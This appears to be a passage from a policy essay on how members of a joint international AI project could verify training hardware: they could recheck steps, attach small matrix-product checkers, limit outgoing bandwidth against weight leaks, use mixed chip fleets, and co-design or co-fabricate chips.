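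Each member could train its own copy of the model on its own chips, but this would multiply the cost and give up much of the point of a joint project. It would be cheaper to train once on the fastest hardware and have each member recheck random steps on chips it trusts. If domestic chips are eight to ten times slower, rechecking 1% of a 10,000-accelerator run takes 800 to 1,000 domestic chips instead of 100 of the faster ones. That is similar to the number of Ascends that post-trained V4-Pro, and a domestic chip programme too small to train a leading model could still supply it. Rechecking would protect the results but would not keep the weights secret, because A's accelerators would still hold them.

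### A small checker beside fast accelerators

A member with no advanced chips could build a much smaller device that checks an accelerator's matrix products. Freivalds' test takes little arithmetic, so a simple chip can check a much faster one. The chip mainly has to read the two input matrices and their claimed product, which total about 400 megabytes if each is 8,192 by 8,192 in bfloat16. If an open chip from an old factory could read 1 gigabyte a second and do a billion operations a second, each check would take 0.4 seconds. An accelerator that performs a quadrillion operations a second would compute about 370 such products in that time.

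One checker per accelerator could therefore test about one product in 370. Once an implant had altered about 1,100 products, the checker would have a 95% chance of having tested at least one of them, although rounding would let small errors through. C would have to connect the checker so that A's driver couldn't choose which products reached it.

A slow domestic accelerator would also run these checks well, because they depend more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic speed. The 950DT has about a seventh of the B300's 4-bit arithmetic speed but half its memory bandwidth (4 terabytes a second against 8).

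A similar device could limit leaks. Suppose the cluster has one outgoing cable and C's device lets through only 1,000 bits a second. Over 90 days, about a gigabyte could leave, or 0.05% of a two-terabyte model. An encryption key would still get through, so the members would also have to keep encrypted copies of the weights away from anyone who might receive the key. The device can't stop data from leaving through hidden radio transmitters or on disks that people carry out.

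The checker is easier to trust than an accelerator because it can be slow, simple and easy to inspect. The members could build it from an open design with an old manufacturing process, then destroy a sample of the chips to image every cell. A checker from one factory could also test a checker from another.

### Mixed fleets

The members could instead spread the work over accelerators from several designers. AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) announced the company's first complete AI rack, which gives buyers an American alternative to NVIDIA's. But accelerators from different designers are hard to combine into one machine because their software, networks and number formats differ. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham found little public evidence that anyone has trained a single model across several vendors' chips. The members could more practically train on one type and use the others for evaluation, fine-tuning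 and rechecking.

A mixed fleet helps C catch wrong results but makes leaks more likely if every type of chip holds the full model. If each of three suppliers independently had a 5% chance of having planted a leak, the chance of at least one would be

$$1-0.95^3 \approx 14\%$$

C can reduce this risk by giving the rechecking machines no outside connection.

Mixing suppliers within the main run also gives less protection than it seems to, because false corrections from one supplier's accelerators still enter the average. Another supplier's machines have to repeat the same batch to catch them.

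### Designing and making chips together

Caliptra shows that competitors can share a security design. Its four founding companies decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), so three companies can outvote one. The same rule among A, B and C would give each of them a veto, since two out of three is only 67%. All four founders are American, so Caliptra is weaker evidence that rival states could share a design.

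Joint design is also slow. OpenTitan took about seven years to reach commercial laptops, and it is tiny compared with an accelerator. A joint project would do better to adapt an existing open design than to start a new one.

Joint fabrication is harder. TSMC owns 70% of its planned factory in Dresden, and Bosch, Infineon and NXP own 10% each. Such a stake may secure supplies, but it doesn't by itself let an owner watch the factory make the masks or choose chips to destroy. C would need those rights in the contract.

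If the members can agree on a design, they can have two factories make it. Chips from rival designers round differently, but two chips with the same circuit description should give identical results for the same instructions and inputs. C could then compare the results bit for bit, which would expose a wrong result caused by an implant at one factory. The comparison would not reveal an implant in the shared design, because it would affect both chips. Adapting an accelerator to a second leading-edge process would be very expensive, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel offer one outside China. Many older factories could make a root of trust, a BMC chip or a small checker, so the members should start with those parts and leave the accelerators to A and B.
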